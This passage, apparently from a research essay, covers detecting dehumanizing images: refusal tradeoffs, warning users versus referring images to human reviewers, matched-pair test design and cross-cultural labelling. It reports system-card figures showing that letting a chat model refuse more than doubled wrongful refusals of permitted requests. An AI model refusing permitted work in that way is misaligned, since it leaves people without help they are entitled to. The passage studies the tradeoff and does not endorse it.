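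In tests reported in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), letting the chat model refuse requests prevented about a third of the unsafe outputs that the system's other checks missed, but more than doubled wrongful refusals. In conversations collected from outside testers who were trying to get around the rules, the share in which the system avoided unsafe output rose from 95.5% to 97.1%, while the share of permitted requests it handled without refusing fell from 94.1% to 85.6%. These results cover every kind of harm, and ordinary users would presumably meet fewer refusals. In the newer card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI doesn't report how often its checks block harmless requests.

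Warning users instead of blocking the image would delay a harmless user by a few seconds but still let them have the picture. A generator could tell the user how others might interpret the image and offer to change it, and a platform could do the same before publication. Users may learn to click past the warnings if most are mistaken, as about 93% would be at 7% precision.

Referral to a person works at much lower precision, because a false alarm mostly wastes a reviewer's time. If each picture took 30 seconds, reviewing the flags from depiction reversal would take about 15 hours per million uploads, and reviewing those from the trained model would take about 118. A subtle picture may well take longer, since the reviewer has to read the caption and replies. Referral is less suitable inside a generator, because strangers would be looking at pictures that users never chose to publish.

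Platforms can combine these responses. Rosen describes Facebook using the same technology to remove posts, route them to reviewers or limit how widely they spread. Limiting the spread while a post waits for review makes sense for a picture that is gaining views quickly, though it temporarily penalizes harmless pictures too.

For now, these detectors seem best used to refer images to human reviewers on platforms and to warn users in generators. Automatic removal would also make software faults more harmful. In late 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled Meta's false positives. Meta says it wants human reviewers to concentrate on the most sensitive and difficult enforcement work, which surely includes pictures of this kind.

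### How to build an adequate test

A better test would vary the target, the animal and the setting one at a time. If a detector misses the kitchen cartoon, researchers could then tell whether it failed to connect the suitcases with immigrants, the rats with contempt, or the broom with extermination. The table shows some variations on that cartoon, with likely interpretations that annotators would have to confirm.

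| Clue to the target | Characters | Setting | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitcases | Rats | Kitchen at night, man with a broom | Immigrants as vermin |
| None | Rats | The same kitchen | A pest problem |
| Suitcases | Rats | A sunny railway platform | A family holiday in a picture book |
| Suitcases | Rabbits | The same kitchen | Unclear, perhaps unwelcome newcomers |
| Suitcases | People | The same kitchen | Perhaps hostile to migrants, but not vermin framing |

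The sewer cartoon needs its own set of images, with and without the rats, the sewage and the religious clothing, to separate vermin framing from filth framing.

Researchers have already built sets like this for memes, including the benign confounders in Hateful Memes. *Small Cues, Big Consequences* (2026) records for each of 9,895 memes whether the cue that would change its label is in the text, the image or both. A test of dehumanizing pictures could record which part of each image would change its label.

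It should also avoid the faults of the older Hateful Memes dataset. *Labels or Input?* (2025) lists repeated templates, a skewed choice of cultures and heavy reliance on captions. A single hateful-or-not label is also not enough. Herrmann and colleagues argue that such a label suits a technical benchmark, but real moderation needs finer distinctions.

Image editors make it easy to produce matched pictures, but they can leave traces. Researchers would need to edit the harmless version as well as the hateful one, or a detector might learn to spot the editing. They could adapt the scoring method that Song and colleagues used for changing rules, giving credit only when a detector gets both pictures in a pair right. A detector that flagged every rat would then score zero on the first two rows of the table.

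The precision of measured recall depends more on the number of scenes than on the number of pictures. If a detector caught either all versions of a scene or none, its recall of depiction reversal on 52 scenes would be uncertain by about seven percentage points either way. Several hundred scenes would make the estimate much more precise.

Matched pictures can't show how many false alarms a platform would get, so the test also needs a random sample of ordinary uploads. The flags in that sample are easy to check. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) explains that misses are much harder to count because they are scattered among the posts that the system let through. If one upload in 1,000 were hateful and a detector caught 92.7% of them, people would have to check about 1.4 million unflagged pictures to find 100 misses. Recall is therefore better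 measured on the matched set.

### Whose labels?

The scenes should come from several cultures, and local people should choose them. Translation is a poor substitute, since Wang and colleagues found that translating a meme's caption before judging it lowered performance. Writing the instructions in the local language and adding an example of each label, chosen by native speakers, generally helped. But with local-language instructions and no examples, GPT-4o mini did worse on average, because it tended to flag slang and aggressive words even in harmless memes. A test therefore also needs hard negatives from each culture.

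People from different countries do not always agree on the labels. In *Multi3Hate*, Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024) had people from several countries label 300 memes in five languages. Pairs of countries agreed on 74% of the memes on average, but the United States and India agreed on only 67%. The models they tested agreed most with the American labels, even when the memes and instructions were in another country's language. A single worldwide label would hide these disagreements, so researchers should report results separately for each culture.

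Annotators from the targeted groups are essential because they are the most likely to recognize the insult. They should first judge the picture without the human version that Chu and colleagues' annotators had studied, and say whom they think it targets. Researchers can't infer the target from the prompt that produced the picture. As *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* points out, the words "Asian man" are clear in a sentence, but viewers may see a more specific identity, or a different one, in an image meant to show an Asian man.

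Rastogi and colleagues' study of 1,000 generated images offers some practical ideas. Raters from at least 20 of the 30 demographic groups judged each image, and they could answer "unsure" if they lacked the cultural knowledge. Each image also stayed hidden until the rater chose to see it, which matters when a study asks people to look at insults to their own group. However, the raters read the prompt first. In a test of subtle images, the prompt would give away the answer, so a general content warning should replace it.
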